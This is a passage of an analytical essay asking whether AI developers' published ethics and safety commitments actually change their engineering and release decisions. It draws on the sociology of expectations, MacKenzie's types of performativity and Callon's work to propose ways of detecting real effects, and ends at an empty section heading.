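# Whether published AI ethics commitments change lab engineering and release decisions

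## What AI developers promise, and what would count as an effect

AI developers publish statements about how they will build, test, release and sell their systems. Google published a list of principles in 2018. Leading American laboratories made promises to the White House in 2023, and most of them have since written long policies on what they will do if one of their systems proves dangerous. A commitment is a public statement in which a developer binds itself, strictly or loosely, to some future practice. For example, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised its safety policy in August 2025, it used discretionary language in several places where the February version had said "would", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

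People disagree about whether published AI ethics commitments change what companies do. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company's 2018 principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" (quoted in Coldewey, 2018, *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*). *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief that drew on interviews with 25 people who work on AI ethics, concluded that many companies had released principles but relatively few had changed their operations much as a result. Checking whether companies kept their promises will not settle the disagreement, because a company can keep a promise to do what it would have done anyway.

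### The kinds of commitment

Ethics principles are short lists of values or prohibitions, usually without tests or deadlines. Google's June 2018 list called for applications that are "socially beneficial", avoid creating or worsening bias, and remain accountable to people. CBS News, in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, pointed out that chief executive Sundar Pichai had not specified how Google would be held to the list. A phrase like "socially beneficial" would be hard to enforce because almost any product team can argue that its product qualifies.

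The same post contained a use restriction. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out several kinds of technology, including weapons and technologies likely to cause overall harm. An outsider at least knows that a breach of such a restriction would take the form of a contract or a product. Google left itself room to keep working with the military, which Pichai said it would do in areas such as veterans' health care and search and rescue.

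Pledges to governments came later. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to conduct internal and external red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, share information about risks, research societal harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

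In July, that text's promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a laboratory slightly behind the leaders could release new models without having to run any of the promised tests. Eight more companies signed in September, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House then changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

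Sixteen organisations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below that point. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

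A safety framework is a developer's policy for severe risks. It sets thresholds (test results or levels of capability), describes the tests for them, and states what the developer will do when a model crosses one. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that have published a safety framework. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, compared frameworks including Meta's. Under Meta's framework, the company does not release a model it rates as High risk, and stops developing one it rates as Critical.

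Developers who pledge resources are promising an input. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means the chips used to train and run models.

Some developers also publish documents that state how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published that January, describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. A spokesperson said it replaced an earlier, simpler list of principles because models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways (Nolan, 2026). Such a document is an indirect commitment, because it describes the model and the developer promises to train the model towards that description.

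### Decisions that a commitment could change

A commitment has an effect only if it changes a decision, and a lab makes many decisions between the first idea for a model and a customer's use of it.

The earliest decision a commitment can affect is which research to pursue. OpenAI's compute pledge addressed this decision, as did the White House signatories' promise to prioritise work on bias and privacy. The next is whether to start a training run, which few promises cover. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate". OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is firmer at the top of its risk scale, where a Critical rating requires the company to halt further development until safeguards and security controls meet a set standard.

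The companies that signed the White House commitments promised outside red-teaming for all major public releases within scope, but they did not set a minimum testing time or name any result that would stop a release. A company that gave outside experts a single week could plausibly claim to have complied.

Meanwhile, the company's own staff can use the model. This internal use matters because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The 2023 promises on testing and reporting apply to public releases. Of the eight promises, only the one to protect unreleased weights clearly covers a model used solely inside the company. The Seoul commitments are broader because they call for risk assessment across a model's whole life.

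Many thresholds apply at public release. Amazon, for instance, commits not to deploy a model publicly once it has crossed a threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. But developers also have options between full release and withholding a model. The framework of Naver, the South Korean internet company, provides for opening some risky systems only to authorised users, and that of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, provides for phased rollouts. A study that recorded only whether a model was released would miss a commitment's effect on how it was released.

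A developer chooses its customers for as long as it sells the model. If use restrictions have any effect, they affect this choice, and the test may come years after release, when an army or a police force asks for a contract.

### Compliance and causal effect

A developer complies with a commitment when its conduct matches the commitment, whatever the cause. The commitment's causal effect is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the commitment.

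Suppose a laboratory has booked an outside firm to test its next model for four weeks in March. In January, with the booking already made, it publishes a promise that outside experts will test every major model for four weeks. The firm completes the test as booked, so the laboratory has complied in full. But the promise had no effect on testing time, because the model would have been tested for four weeks anyway.

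Suppose instead that the laboratory had planned only one week of testing, makes the same promise, and then stops after three weeks when a competitor is about to release. It has broken its promise, but the promise has still added two weeks of testing. Whether a laboratory keeps a promise therefore doesn't show whether the promise changed what it did, since even full compliance can go with no effect.

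A laboratory could plausibly promise work it had already scheduled. When the White House commitments appeared, the law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), described red-teaming as a practice in which many AI companies already engaged. The signatories acknowledged in the text of the commitments that robust red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", so they had a commercial reason to do it anyway, which made the promise easy to keep.

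Such a promise might still matter later. If the company cuts its testing budget in a bad year, the published promise makes the cut more embarrassing, and the effect then appears at a release nobody had in mind when the company made the promise. Sociologists call a statement about the future performative when it helps to bring about or prevent what it describes. A finding of no effect at one release therefore doesn't rule out an effect at another.

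Claude's constitution raises a different problem, which is whether the supposed cause is the text or its publication. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got a newly released model, Claude Opus 4.5, to produce a long description of Claude's values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the document in training. The text may well have shaped that model, but its publication cannot have done so, because Anthropic did not publish it until January, after the training.

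### Rule and restraint: four combinations

Nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the promise, so most of the evidence consists of individual cases. The cases differ in whether a published rule existed and whether the developer showed restraint by testing longer, delaying a release, limiting access or turning a customer away.

Developers often cite cases in which a company showed restraint after adopting a rule. In 2025, several announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold in their frameworks, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. Such cases can prove that a company complied with its rule, but they cannot by themselves prove that the rule caused the safeguards, because the company might have added them out of ordinary prudence. They are still some evidence that the rule had an effect, and that evidence is stronger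 when the company gave up a lot by showing restraint and when the details of the restraint follow the rule's wording more closely than general caution would require.

If a rule applied and the developer showed no restraint, the rule was not sufficient on that occasion. (A threshold does not apply until a model crosses it.) The rule may still have had some effect. OpenAI's compute pledge shows how hard such cases can be to judge. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team that was promised it. They said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% and repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, and it disbanded the team within a year of announcing it. One source said that the team never learned how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each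 of four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

OpenAI's wording also leaves room for doubt, because it dedicated the compute to the problem and expected "many teams to contribute", so chips that other teams used might have counted. I don't think these doubts do much to defend a company that broke up the team with three years of the pledge left. But the team did receive some compute, and in December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The public promise had an effect on the team's compute if the team would have received even less without it, but Kahn's sources do not address this.

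AI developers also hold back without a published rule. Days before Google published its AI principles, it confirmed that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, according to CBS News. The published list therefore cannot have caused that decision, though an unpublished draft may have influenced it, since Google had been working on policies in this area for years. The list could still matter, because a written rule may continue to restrain the company after the pressure behind the original decision has gone.

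A developer that has no rule and shows no restraint is weak evidence alone, but it provides a comparison that the other cases lack. If developers without a rule release a capability unguarded in the same months that developers with a rule add safeguards to theirs, that suggests the rule had an effect. The comparison is limited because cautious companies may be the first to sign. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House commitments tended to score higher on keeping them, which could be due to the promise or to the kind of company that makes one.

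### Rival explanations, and why outsiders rarely see the decision

AI developers may show restraint for reasons other than their promises, and several may apply at once. The most obvious is law. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier orders that had set federal safety requirements. Whether law can explain a company's restraint therefore depends on where and when the company acted.

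Concern for reputation is harder to separate from the commitment, because embarrassment is one of the main ways a broken promise hurts a company. It counts as a rival explanation only where the conduct would have caused the same scandal if the company had made no promise.

A company may also hold a model back because it doesn't work well enough, or because the company lacks the chips to train it or serve it to customers. Either delay can be mistaken for caution. A recent incident can also frighten management into restraint. Stanford HAI links the growth of AI ethics in industry to a backlash against technology companies after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. An incident can lead a company both to adopt a new rule and to show more restraint, which makes the rule look like the cause of the restraint.

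These explanations imply different timing. A delay caused by a shortage of chips should end when the chips arrive, and a delay caused by a technical fault should end when engineers fix it. Restraint caused by fear after an incident should begin after that incident and may fade as news coverage declines. If a threshold is the cause, restraint should begin when a test shows that a model has crossed it and last until the safeguards named in the framework are in place.

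To check even this much, an outsider needs to know when the test results came in and which options management rejected, and developers keep much of that private. Bengio and colleagues report that developers know the results of internal evaluations and the safety problems that arise during development, while outsiders often do not. They also found no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks. The laboratories themselves define what safety means, evaluate whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. If a company privately decides not to start a training run, there may be no public record of that decision.

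Employees could fill some of the gap, but they take a risk when they speak. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity for criticising the company or for acknowledging that the clause existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

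Public documents give outsiders little evidence of whether a commitment changed what a company did. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish such evidence, so a company could honour the others without leaving any public evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they did and whether the commitment changed their actions, which the 2023 signatories did not promise to do.

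## From generic to strong effects: the sociology of expectations

Well before AI companies began publishing promises, sociologists were asking whether promises change the future. From the 1990s, they studied what happens when scientists and companies announce that a new drug, crop or machine is on its way. The central claim of their field, the sociology of expectations, is that a promise about a technology helps to create that technology, because people who believe the promise put money and work into fulfilling it and then expect results.

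Harro van Lente summarized the idea in 1993: "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". Pollock and Williams (2010) quote this line in *The business of expectations* and review those reasons. Customers gain confidence in a product that does not exist yet, and competitors may give up on a rival one. The company's engineers get a direction and a justification for work whose outcome is uncertain. Brown and Michael (2003) write in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most at this early stage, when nobody can yet show that the technology is useful and investors have to keep paying.

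*On the economics of techno-scientific promises* argues that a promise is more attractive when it answers a problem people already consider urgent, and more credible when the promiser has a good record and good connections. In the 1980s, promoters of genetically modified crops offered them as the solution to world hunger, and molecular biologists presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology whose potential had run out. Once one option attracts the funding, others can fail for lack of it, so a promise can come true partly because its believers stopped funding the alternatives. According to the same essay, research on genetically modified plants shut out farming methods based on ecology in this way, even though those methods might have brought wide benefits.

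Mads Borup and colleagues argued in 2006 that people who make a promise also become responsible for keeping it, so others can later hold them to account. Brown and Michael point to clinical biotechnology, where failed expectations badly damaged the reputation of whole professions. Pollock and Williams find this argument intuitively right but too general. If a prediction reaches decades ahead and comes with enough scientific caveats, nobody will have to answer for it when it fails.

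### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy

The standard example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that the complexity and processing power of microchips would go on growing by the same multiple in each period. If the number of components doubles every year, for example, a manufacturer whose chips hold 1,000 components will be making chips with about a million ten years later.

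In van Lente's account, the prediction came true through a series of decisions. Industrialists and engineers found it convincing and acted on it by funding research into ever smaller circuits. Their spending gave other firms a reason to accept the prediction and spend too. The research produced better chips, and each year the prediction held made it easier to believe for the next.

Suppose a company that makes machines for chip factories must decide whether to spend four years developing one that can print much finer circuits. The machine will sell only if chipmakers want such circuits by then. A manager who trusts the prediction can use it to estimate what they will want, so she funds the machine. When it is ready, chipmakers can produce the circuits she expected them to need. Had she doubted the prediction, they might have had to wait.

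The name also helped. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* observes that calling a man-made pattern a "law" makes it sound inescapable, although it holds only if people supply enough money and effort. Physics also limits how far a circuit can shrink, however confident people are. Pollock and Williams stress that neither van Lente nor the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who takes a similar view of the microchip, treats technology as a simple product of promises. New competitors or unexpected obstacles can upset a belief that a whole industry shares.

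The accuracy of Moore's prediction doesn't by itself show that the prediction had any effect. Moore may have understood where chip engineering was heading, and manufacturers already had commercial reasons to make better chips. Evidence that the prediction was self-fulfilling has to come from what firms did, such as setting their research budgets and deadlines by Moore's curve. Van Lente's account explains how the prediction could have sped up progress, but doesn't show how much slower progress would have been without it.

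### MacKenzie's four types

Sociologists took the word "performative" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances such as "I promise" or "I bet", by which the speaker acts rather than reports a fact. MacKenzie (2006) applied the word to economics in *Is Economics Performative?*, writing that to call economics performative is to claim that it "does things" as well as describing them. His main case was a formula for the price of an option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

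MacKenzie distinguished four types of performativity. Performativity is generic when people in the economy use a piece of economics, such as a theory or a data set, and effective when that use affects economic processes. In Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a theory makes the economy more like the theory's description of it, which is close to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In counterperformativity, using the theory makes the economy less like that description.

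The usual illustration of the Barnesian type is the option formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton developed in the early 1970s. Brisset, a historian of economic thought, dates its success on the Chicago options exchange to between 1973 and 1987, when traders used it to anticipate prices. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the formula did not succeed by discovering an existing pattern. Markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and traders used it to find and profit from mispriced options, which would tend to push prices towards the formula. CFA Institute's review of *Do Economists Make Markets?* notes MacKenzie's report that actual prices came to match the formula more closely. This is better evidence than the chip case offers, because anyone with the records can compare prices with the formula before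 and after traders adopted it.

The same review describes investment funds that exploit anomalies, which are patterns of unusual profit that should not exist in an efficient market. This trading eliminates the anomalies and so makes markets more like the theory of efficient markets, which is a Barnesian effect. But if an economist has published a paper saying that a certain kind of share is reliably underpriced, the same trading makes that claim less true, which is a counterperformative effect. A claim about performativity therefore has to specify which statement it concerns.

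The "generic" type causes the most confusion. Pollock and Williams say it covers theories that have little or no observable effect when people apply them. MacKenzie (2006) applies the term whenever people use an aspect of economics in economic practice. The definition in his book of the same year, which Mäki (2013) quotes in *Performativity*, also requires only use, whether or not that use changes anything. A theory that transforms a market is therefore generically performative by MacKenzie's definition, because traders use it, but not by Pollock and Williams's.

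The narrower meaning is more useful for commitments because the dispute is about whether people merely cite a promise or also act on it. Here, "generic effect" means that people use or cite a commitment but little or nothing observable changes. If an investigator finds staff quoting a safety policy, that is enough to show that the policy is generically performative in MacKenzie's sense. To show a generic effect in the narrower sense, the investigator must also look for a change in conduct and find little or none.

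Even then the boundary is unclear. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, asks how participants in a market could adopt a new model without changing the market, given that their behaviour is part of it. The same difficulty arises inside a company. If testers spend an afternoon filling in a form because a policy requires it, the policy has changed what they do, but anyone who counts that as an effect will find effects everywhere. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, similarly complains that, since markets consist of what people do, an economic theory can count as performative merely because people are doing something with it, which is not very interesting. A sensible investigator will name in advance the decision that matters, such as whether to release a model, and ask whether it changed.

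Healy also describes the opposite error, which MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that an arbitrary formula could succeed if people with enough authority proposed it. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review MacKenzie co-wrote, does list the credibility of a statement and the legitimacy of its proponents among the conditions for success. But it adds that the people and things the statement concerns must be receptive, and that a declaration alone is not enough.

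### Gartner and the three kinds of promissory work

MacKenzie's types describe effects without explaining why one statement about the future changes a market while another has no effect. Pollock and Williams studied this question at Gartner, the largest industry analyst firm in information technology. Its analysts predict how technologies will develop and judge the companies that sell them, and buyers pay for this research. Pollock and Williams call such firms "promissory organisations" because they both make promises and scrutinise other people's.

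Analysts tend to be secretive about how they reach their judgements, so the researchers studied Gartner's influence wherever they could get access. One of them spent almost a year inside an English local authority as it chose a computer system. A few years later, during a study of how companies design large software packages, they observed Gartner compiling one of its rankings. They also went to industry conferences, where they watched its analysts deal with customers. The researchers acknowledge that opportunism and luck shaped the study as much as theory did.

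The local authority, which the researchers call Melchester Council, wanted software for managing its dealings with the public. Some of its staff favoured a supplier given the name NewVendor, but were worried that nobody at the council had heard of it. An IT manager asked Gartner about the company. Gartner's analysts in Britain and the United States had not heard of it either, and Gartner wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. NewVendor protested that Gartner had no category for what it sold. A Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to read too much into Gartner's not having known of it. The council still dropped NewVendor shortly afterwards.

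Pollock and Williams call Gartner's market classification infrastructural knowledge. Such definitions have a strong and lasting influence, and people rely on them without noticing until something doesn't fit. At Melchester, the absence of a category seems to have mattered more than the analyst's later good opinion. But the council was nervous about an unknown supplier before anyone called Gartner, and the study does not establish that it would otherwise have bought from NewVendor.

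The statements in the conference case were of a very different kind. A Gartner analyst reviewed his old predictions in front of more than 200 people who worked in university computing and asked for a show of hands on each. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. Very few hands went up. He had also predicted that Western Governors University, a new online institution, would have a dramatic impact on higher education, and the audience laughed at the mention of its name. He replied that it had at least made university presidents think about technology. Nobody seemed to hold the errors against him.

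Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose". The analyst had circulated them, and Gartner then did little to build on or defend them. They may have attracted some attention for a time, but being wrong about them had few consequences. This goes against the view that failed expectations damage reputations, or at least limits that view to expectations that someone has relied on.

The last case is Gartner's best-known product, the Magic Quadrant, a chart that rates software suppliers on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". It places each supplier in one of four boxes: leader, challenger, visionary or niche player. Critics call the chart subjective and biased, yet people in the industry say it can determine whether a product succeeds or fails. One supplier complained to a customer that it had proved every sentence of a Gartner analyst's assessment wrong, and that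 this had only made the analyst more hostile.

Gartner put a great deal of work into this ranking. Its analysts taught buyers that they could no longer just compare the functions of software packages and should judge the supplier too, because they were entering a long partnership with it. The two scales of the Magic Quadrant measure the supplier. Analysts gathered opinions from a wide network of customers. The researchers overheard one analyst tell an IT manager that a customer was £2 million over budget with a supplier before installation had begun. The manager blamed the customer's inexperience, and the analyst had to defend his view. A senior analyst said that any publication took him 42 days to get through internal review, and that as many as 16 or 17 colleagues might examine a controversial one.

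Pollock and Williams describe this kind of work as "statements and their world", borrowing the sociologist Michel Callon's idea that a successful theory needs a network of people and things that fits it. Such statements have a strong but contested influence. Across the three cases, the more influential statements were also held to more account. Gartner researched and defended the classifications and rankings that shaped purchases, and suppliers challenged them. The predictions that had only a passing influence faced little scrutiny, and nobody suffered for getting them wrong.

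Three cases from one firm cannot show that accountability produces influence. Influence may instead produce accountability, because suppliers have good reason to attack a ranking that costs them sales, and Gartner then has to defend it. Pollock and Williams say that rankings must be accountable because they create winners and losers. Their typology, which they call a first attempt, still suggests where to look. If nobody challenges a company's ethical principle when a product comes up for approval, and nobody has to defend a decision under it, the principle is probably a vision let loose. A threshold that testers and product managers regularly argue over is more likely to be affecting releases.

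### What each type of effect would look like

Suppose that an AI company publishes a commitment not to release any model that can complete more than 50 of a fixed set of 100 hacking tasks without human help. Its next three models complete 20, 31 and 38 of the tasks, and it releases all of them. The company has kept its promise, but no model came near the threshold. We can learn what effect the promise has only from how the company behaves around the tests, or from what it does when a model crosses the threshold.

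If the effect is generic, the threshold will appear in speeches, recruitment material and the reports published with each model, but the release process will stay the same. The company may well run the hacking test, but the results will arrive after managers have fixed the launch date, and nobody will have planned for a score above 50. Budgets and testing times will be the same as before January, or the same as those of a competitor that made no promise.

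An effective commitment changes decisions in observable ways. The company might hire people to build the hacking tasks, start testing a month earlier, or drop a training method that raises hacking scores. A team that works only on the 100 tasks is stronger evidence of an effect than a general round of safety hiring after January, because the team is hard to explain without the threshold, while the general hiring could have many causes. Even with such changes, the promise may not come true, since the company could build an excellent test and still release a model that scores 60.

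In the Barnesian case, the company's releases become more like the promise than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a model scores 57 in September. The company holds it back, loses customers to a competitor selling a similar one, and releases it only after retraining lowers the score to 45. The competitor's release makes commercial unreadiness a less likely explanation for the delay, and the release date follows the score. One such delay could still be due to a cautious chief executive. The effect is strong if it lasts and other people have to take it into account. Product managers would book the hacking test before announcing a date, customers would write X into their contracts, and a new chief executive who wanted to drop the rule would have to justify that to them.

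The threshold could also backfire. If a score above 50 blocks a release, managers have a reason to avoid finding out that a model can score that high. They might give the testers a week instead of a month, or let them test only a weaker version. They might also discourage elicitation, which means using better instructions and tools to draw out everything a model can do. A model that could complete 60 tasks might then score 44, and the company would release it in apparent good faith. Without the promise, the company might have tested the model properly, seen the danger and held it back.

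An investigator could recognise this case by checking whether testing effort fell after January, particularly for the most capable models, and whether outside testers got much higher scores from the same model. Unusually many scores just under 50 would be another sign, though a company could produce that pattern honestly by training its models to stay below the threshold.

A company's promise not to release dangerous models is counterperformative only if it makes such releases more likely. If the company would have released the same dangerous model with or without the promise, the promise failed but was not counterperformative. MacKenzie and Bamford note in *Counterperformativity* that performative statements often fail. A counterperformative effect can also be strong, because a habit of shallow testing may last for years and competitors may copy it.

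### Promises about one's own conduct

Moore's prediction concerned a whole industry, and no single firm could make it come true. A company that promises not to release certain models controls much of the outcome itself, and can keep the promise even if no investor, customer or competitor believes it. When many separate firms behave as a forecast said they would, a plausible explanation is that they all believed it. A single company that keeps its promise may have already planned to act that way, so a kept promise is weaker evidence of performativity than a fulfilled forecast.

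Control also gives the company easy ways to make its promise come true. It wrote the definition of X, chooses the testers, and can raise the threshold when a model is about to cross it. Moore could not have saved a failing prediction by redefining "component" for everyone else. An investigator therefore has to compare later releases with the January wording, even if the company has since changed it.

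Austin's original examples help to separate the promise a company makes by publishing a commitment from the effects of that promise. He called promises and bets commissives, Ortmann explains, because they commit the speaker to future action. Mäki argues that saying "I promise" in the right circumstances does not cause a promise but is the act of promising. Whatever happens afterwards is a matter of cause and effect. A company has therefore made its promise as soon as it publishes the commitment, even if the head of product never reads it. Publication is proof that the commitment "did something", but only in the sense that the company made a promise.

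A promise creates an obligation that a forecast lacks. The Gartner analyst could laugh with his audience about distance learning because he had never promised to bring it about. A company that releases a model above X after promising not to has broken its word, and people who relied on the promise have a grievance. Accountability should therefore matter more for promises than for forecasts, provided that someone outside the release decision can tell when a promise has been broken.

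The people who make a company's promise may also not be the ones who decide whether to keep it. The executives who publish the threshold in January may have left by September, and those who then decide on the release have a launch date and sales targets to meet. Whether they hold back will depend partly on other people. A tester can cite the promise when asking for two more weeks. Researchers who joined the company because of the promise may threaten to leave, and a bank that chose the company's models for the same reason may complain. These people believed the promise and changed their own plans, roughly as the makers of factory machines did with Moore's prediction, and this makes the promise harder to abandon. The mechanism that van Lente described still applies here, and an investigator can look for it by asking who would lose something if the company dropped the rule.

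The company has even less control when competitors are close behind. It loses less by holding back a model if it expects them to hold back theirs, so a shared expectation of restraint could help to fulfil itself, much as the shared expectation of better chips did. An expectation that competitors will release their models can also fulfil itself. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* notes that people who promote new technologies often warn that there will be no place left for latecomers. An executive who believes this about AI will expect competitors to release whatever they can, and will find it harder to keep a promise to hold back a model.

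## What strong effects require: stable networks and their assumptions

A competitor's launch makes a promise of restraint harder to keep. The French sociologist Michel Callon studied the conditions that let a claim withstand that kind of pressure. His best-known case, about shellfish, is useful here because it involved an alliance that seemed stable and then collapsed.

### Callon's scallops

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, followed three researchers who wanted to rebuild the scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay, Brittany. Catches there fell steadily through the 1970s, and starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had almost emptied the fishing grounds at Brest. The researchers had visited Japan, where growers sheltered scallop larvae from predators by letting them anchor to netted bags hung in the sea, called collectors. Nobody knew whether the French species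 would anchor too.

The researchers argued that everyone involved needed the answer. The fishermen wanted to keep earning a living, other scientists wanted to know more about a neglected species, and the scallops would survive only if something protected their young. Callon calls the researchers' question an obligatory passage point, a point that others must go through to get what they want.

The researchers then had to hold these allies in place. They showed the fishermen's representatives graphs of the falling stock and presented papers to other scientists. The larvae took the most work. Of six lines of collectors, only four worked properly. Straw and broom were too dense to let water circulate. Larvae anchored best in the inner bay, where the tidal currents were weakest. By November 1974, a scientific meeting at Brest had accepted that the species anchors, based on about a hundred anchored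 larvae.

In the following years the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged the protected area where the first scallops were growing, although their elected representatives had fully supported the project. The laboratory's director and the project's funders began to have doubts.

This failure bears on company promises in two ways. First, the fishermen's representatives agreed without argument, but their agreement bound nobody. A chief executive's signature on a safety commitment may likewise fail to bind the people who run a launch. Second, the larvae matter as much as the people. Callon deliberately describes people and shellfish in the same vocabulary, which sounds odd but shows that a plan can fail because an animal or a machine doesn't do what the plan needs, even when the people agree.

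### A release gate that no model can bypass

Callon later extended this thinking to economic theories. As Pollock and Williams explain, he holds that a theory refers to a particular "world" and succeeds if its supporters create that world, which other people then have to take into account. He calls the theory and its world together a sociotechnical *agencement*, a French word close to "arrangement". Unal and colleagues define an *agencement* as a specific combination of people and non-human things that has the capacity to act, and they sort its parts into devices, actors, representations and networks.

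Engineers at the imaginary company with the limit of 50 hacking tasks out of 100 could program the release system to copy a model to the machines that serve customers only if the file carries a digital signature from the testing team. The team would sign only after the model had attempted all 100 tasks and completed 50 or fewer. The representations are the published threshold and the score. The devices are the test, the signature and the release software, and the actors include testers, engineers and product managers. The network is the set of working links between them, such as the rule that testers do not report to the head of product.

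This gate is an obligatory passage point because everyone who wants something from the launch must go through it. Without a signature, the sales team gets no revenue and the researchers get no users for their model. A policy document that the same people could ignore would not be an obligatory passage point.

The gate is no longer obligatory once people can bypass it. A vice-president might have the power to override it. Engineers might launch a "preview" from a different system, or treat a retrained model as a minor update covered by the old signature. To find out whether a company has a real gate, an investigator should therefore ask what happens to an unsigned model and who can override a refusal.

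The company might have built such a gate anyway. But once the gate is in place, somebody has to override it for a dangerous launch to go ahead, which probably leaves a record, whereas without it the launch would go ahead unless somebody stepped forward to stop it.

Santos and Rodrigues (2009) concluded that the research up to then did not support Callon's claim that people can make economic theory true by construction. A similar doubt applies to the gate. Good engineering can ensure that no unsigned model reaches customers, but keeping out dangerous models also depends on whether 100 hacking tasks measure the danger.

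### Promises as structures that others fill in

Companies rarely have such a gate when they publish a promise. In the thesis *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) mainly argues that people convert promises into requirements, and traces this at several connected levels, up to the worldwide race for high-definition television. Van Lente and Arie Rip developed the idea in a 1998 essay, describing expectations as "prospective structures" that actors fill in later. Such a promise outlines roles and tasks before anyone takes them on.

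The Seoul commitments of 2024 fit this description well. They left each signatory to decide where a severe risk becomes intolerable, so somebody at each company had to choose a threshold, find or write a test for it and decide who would read the results. Zhu's count of twelve developers with published safety frameworks suggests many companies did at least part of this work. OpenAI may never have filled in the details of its compute pledge, since one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the figure.

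Whoever fills in the details of a vague commitment also decides much of what it requires. People have a reason to set a threshold high if they will later have to delay their own launches under it. Such a commitment can therefore produce a lot of real activity, such as hiring, testing and documentation, without changing release decisions.

### People who stay and want compatible things

Callon's case and the later work on expectations suggest five conditions for a promise to have a lasting effect. Its supporters must stay, their interests must remain aligned, its categories and thresholds must keep their meaning, the devices it relies on must keep working, and newcomers must be unable to disrupt the arrangement. None of these conditions has held securely at the leading AI labs.

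Staff often move between labs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later. In June 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Companies also change hands. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, which put xAI's safety policy under a parent company that had not written it, although Elon Musk ran both companies.

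High turnover is a reason to doubt promises that rest on personal judgement, but it is weak evidence against promises that engineers have built into the release process. A promise that relies on one respected researcher refusing to approve a bad launch may lapse when she leaves. A software gate would still work after she resigned, provided that her successor applied the same standard before signing. People who move can also take good testing methods to a competitor.

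New funding can make interests within a network diverge even when nobody leaves. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) writes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round ever by a private technology start-up. OpenAI announced that round, of up to $40 billion, in March 2025. SoftBank, the Japanese investor that led it, said the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October.

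The condition concerned corporate structure, not safety tests, so it doesn't show that investors weakened any safety commitment. It does show what a binding promise looks like in this industry, with a deadline, a named party who could enforce it and a penalty for missing it. Published ethics commitments usually lack these features. Investors might favour caution, since a disaster could destroy the value of their shares. But if a safety team needs another month of testing in the week before a launch, an investor who needs revenue soon won't want the delay.

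Governments are allies too, and their policies can change. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments made them to an administration that wanted federal rules on AI safety. The administration that took office in January 2025 revoked its predecessor's main order on the subject. The voluntary commitments remained in effect because the 2023 text kept them in place until regulation covered substantially the same issues. But the administration that had asked for them was gone, so a company that broke one had less reason to fear pressure from the White House.

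### Thresholds that keep their meaning, and tests that keep working

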